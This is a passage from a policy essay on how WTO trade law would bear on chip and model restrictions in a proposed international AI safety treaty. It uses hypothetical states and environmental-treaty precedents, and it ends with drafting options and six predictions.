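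Estland would also propose a less restrictive measure, such as selling the chips on condition that inspectors can visit the data centre. Norland could answer that inspectors need the cooperation of Estland's government, and that Estland's company may still rent monitored chips inside the treaty area. This answer could weaken once chips can report securely on their own use, because refusing to sell them may then no longer be necessary. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such chips are two to five years away.

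Under the chapeau, the shrimp rulings would help Norland on two points. The treaty is open to Estland, so Norland has made an effort to negotiate, and Norland's own laboratories obey the same limits on training. Estland would have the stronger case on flexibility and fair procedure. The draft denies chips even to a non-member with excellent safety rules, although a "presumption" of denial leaves some room for exceptions. It also gives non-members no hearing, and the council that controls the treaty starts with two governments.

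Norland would have a decent chance of winning on AI chips if it had examined Estland's safety rules before refusing. It would have a much worse chance if it had refused ordinary laptop processors under the 28-nanometre rule, because their link to superintelligence is remote.

### A model barred because of how it was trained

Suppose Norland requires a licence for any training run above the threshold and refuses models trained without one. It then blocks a model from a company in Estland, which has no licensing system, even though the model performs as well as a licensed one from Sudland.

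The lawyers would first have to settle whether the model is a good or a service. If it is a service, Article VII of the services agreement (GATS) may help Estland. A government may recognise another country's licences, but it must give other members an adequate opportunity to negotiate similar recognition. Norland would be open to a challenge if it had a recognition agreement with Sudland and ignored Estland's requests to negotiate one.

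If the model counts as a good, Estland would argue that it is "like" the licensed one, because lacking a licence doesn't change what the model does. Based on the rulings so far, Norland would probably need an exception.

Estland's best argument that the licence is unnecessary is that Norland could test the finished model instead. Norland could reply that a test may miss a danger, because developers often discover what a system can do only after training or release, as Belfield points out. It could add that training is itself hazardous, because a laboratory may lose control of a system, or thieves may steal it, before anyone sells it. This is a stronger reason for a licence, but it means that Norland is regulating conduct inside Estland. The palm oil panel found that the global effects of greenhouse gases created a sufficient nexus, and Norland would argue that a dangerous model would also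 cross borders. The argument is plausible, but no tribunal has tested it on a risk that has not yet caused the harm in question.

A standard written by an international body would help if the TBT Agreement applied, which is uncertain. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization they propose could write one. They also consider starting with a small set of states, which is easier to negotiate. But after the tuna label ruling, the standard would help only if other countries could freely join the organization.

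Their proposal is also weak under the shrimp rulings because the organization would certify countries rather than companies. A careful laboratory in Estland could not sell its model if its government failed certification. The first American shrimp rules had the same fault. Trager and colleagues chose this design so that national regulators could inspect laboratories without passing secrets to an international agency. Norland could keep most of that benefit by letting individual foreign laboratories apply to its own regulator.

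The proposed ban on goods that embody uncertified AI would be much harder to operate. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. The Montreal Protocol's parties declined to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and tracing a model's use through a supply chain looks even harder than tracing the use of CFCs.

Trager and colleagues conclude in an appendix that trade restrictions of this kind are "prima facie" lawful and would likely pass the necessity test if they reduced the risk effectively. That seems fair, but they say little there about the chapeau, under which the original shrimp ban, the Brazilian tyre ban, the sealskin ban and the palm oil rule all failed.

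### Six predictions

**The WTO is unlikely to rule against a trade restriction that an AI treaty requires.** No such ruling for an environmental treaty is reported in the literature. This is moderate evidence about a treaty that nearly everyone joins and weak evidence about one that leaves out a large economy. Even at face value, the record is consistent with a fair amount of risk. Morin and colleagues counted 32 environmental agreements that regulate exports to non-parties. If one in eleven such agreements eventually drew an adverse ruling, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among 32.

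**Governments will challenge restrictions that other governments design on their own.** The evidence for this is strong, because China has already complained about the American chip controls and Russia about the EU's carbon levy. How such challenges end is less certain. Rangel's *WTO General Exceptions* counts 48 attempts to use the general exceptions, of which Public Citizen accepts two as successful. But the United States kept a shrimp ban and the EU kept a sealskin ban by revising them after they lost, so a defeat is often less damaging than the count suggests.

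**WTO law will affect how an AI treaty's clauses on non-members are written more than whether they are included.** In 1987 the negotiators of the ozone treaty took legal advice, kept their ban on trade with non-members and exempted those that met the treaty's controls. The evidence for this prediction is moderate, because nobody knows which clauses other negotiators never proposed. Exporters usually use trade law to keep selling, as rich ones did in the Cartagena talks. Under an AI treaty, the exporters would be refusing to sell, and the countries with the best legal arguments would be buyers with little bargaining power.

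**Restricting trade with non-members will persuade some of them to join.** The evidence for this is weak. Scholars dispute how much trade bans helped the Montreal Protocol gain members, and the statistical link between trade restrictions in treaties and new members is fragile. But it is hard to believe that losing access to chips would have no effect.

**WTO committees will exchange information and adopt no rule.** The evidence for this is strong, because members have discussed environmental treaties since 1995 without agreeing on a rule about them. The World Economic Forum's *An Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence and International Trade* (2024) describes the WTO as one of the few places where governments can effectively discuss generative AI and harmonise its regulation. Governments could well discuss it there, but the record gives little reason to expect harmonised rules.

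**Countries without chip industries will almost certainly object.** Developing countries have made similar objections to environmental measures for decades. Aaronson's *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (2025) finds that current AI policies favour countries with the largest technology firms, and that most countries can't match the leaders' spending. Critics can also point to American policy. The United States is tightening reviews of chip sales while promoting exports of complete packages of American AI technology, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). A safety rule that moved customers from foreign chips to American cloud services would look like a sales strategy. Still, some of these countries might want strict rules, as African governments did with hazardous waste, because a reckless laboratory would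 endanger them too and they would get none of its profits.

### Where the comparison is weakest

Chips are worth much more than most of the goods in the environmental record. At about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100s for one large data centre cost roughly $3 billion, which is more than the low end of the annual retaliation Indonesia is seeking over palm oil. A sale that large is worth a lawsuit, unlike a container of dirty plastic. This difference mainly weakens the prediction that nobody will win a ruling against a treaty-required measure.

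The supply of chips is also more concentrated. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines they require. Belfield reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each controlled dual-use product in nuclear trade. This concentration strengthens the prediction about new members, because a country outside the agreement would have few other places to buy chips. But it weakens the prediction about WTO law in the talks, because a few supplier governments could settle the terms and ignore buyers' legal objections.

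Taiwan makes most of the chips, which creates another problem. It is outside the Montreal Protocol, and a treaty led partly by China would probably exclude it too. The treaty would then deny Taiwan chip-making equipment unless the drafters made special arrangements.

Governments defending environmental measures had to rely on the general exceptions, while those restricting AI can also invoke the security exception. If panels accepted it readily, members of an AI agreement would have less reason to exempt careful outsiders or give them a hearing. That possibility weakens the prediction that trade law will shape the agreement's clauses. But panels may not accept the security defense. Kim (2025) argues that even American chip subsidies adopted partly for security reasons would not qualify under either set of exceptions.

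Without a working Appellate Body, Norland could lose a case to Estland, appeal, and leave its rules unchanged. The United States rewrote its shrimp rules when rulings still became binding, so that example is now weaker evidence that governments will repair defective measures. A lack of lawsuits would also be weaker evidence that outsiders accept the treaty's restrictions.

The rivalry between the United States and China could be the biggest problem with the comparison. Trager and colleagues contrast AI with nuclear power and aviation, where the great powers largely wanted the same rules. If the United States led a treaty that China refused to join, the clause on non-members would amount to the present chip controls, applied by more countries. China would probably add the clause to its existing complaint or restrict mineral exports in return. It would also try harder to make its own chips,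 which makes the prediction about new members less reliable for China, the country whose membership matters most. If both powers joined, very few other countries could realistically stay out.

### What to write into the treaty

A savings clause could make the treaty prevail over WTO rules among its members. The clause would be more useful here than in most environmental treaties, because the superintelligence draft lets the Executive Council refuse chip-making equipment even to members. Without it, a refused member might bring a WTO case despite having promised to accept the council's decisions. The main weakness of the clause is that it can't bind countries outside the treaty, and after the *Peru* ruling a WTO panel might ignore it between treaty members too. The Cartagena negotiations also showed that a dispute over such a clause can end in wording that leaves the question unresolved. A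 WTO waiver would give firmer protection. In 2003 WTO members granted one for the Kimberley Process, under which participants refuse rough diamonds from non-participants to keep armed groups from financing wars. But the diamond scheme had broad support, and WTO members normally decide on waivers by consensus, so a single excluded country could block one for chips.

Drafters could instead treat outsiders as members if they meet the same safety standards, as the Montreal Protocol does. This would remove Estland's best argument under the chapeau and offer a way to deal with Taiwan. It would also reduce the pressure to join, and someone would have to verify outsiders' compliance. Existing laws give little basis for judging whether an outsider's standards match. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that these jurisdictions address the same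 subjects in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Only the European Union and Korea combine a definition of the models they regulate with a quantitative trigger. An exemption would therefore have to require inspections and computing limits, and few outsiders would qualify at first. It still seems worth including, because selling chips to a country that accepts the same inspections as members would do little to weaken the treaty.

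The UN Security Council could require every state to refuse chips to unmonitored facilities. This is the strongest legal route, since a binding decision would bring Norland within the security exception and bind Estland too. The decision would have to require the refusal explicitly, because a recommendation would leave Norland with much the same legal problem. The superintelligence draft mentions an appeal to the Council only as a step before members use force. A treaty led by the United States and China would already have the support of two of the five veto powers. Russia, France and Britain would have to agree or abstain, and Trager and colleagues doubt that the five share enough interests in AI. Countries without a permanent seat may also resent a rule that the five would never apply to themselves.

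The agreement could offer poorer members money, technical help or access to computing power. Trager and colleagues propose that the certifying organization monitor companies directly for governments that lack their own inspectors, which would make membership cheaper. Help would also strengthen the legal defence, because unequal assistance counted against the first American shrimp rules. Environmental treaties with a fund have also attracted more new members, though ambitious treaties may be more likely to have one. However, assistance would be expensive, and giving away chips would spread the equipment that the treaty tries to track. Members could instead offer time on monitored chips in their own data centres, but the recipients would then depend on those members to keep the service running.
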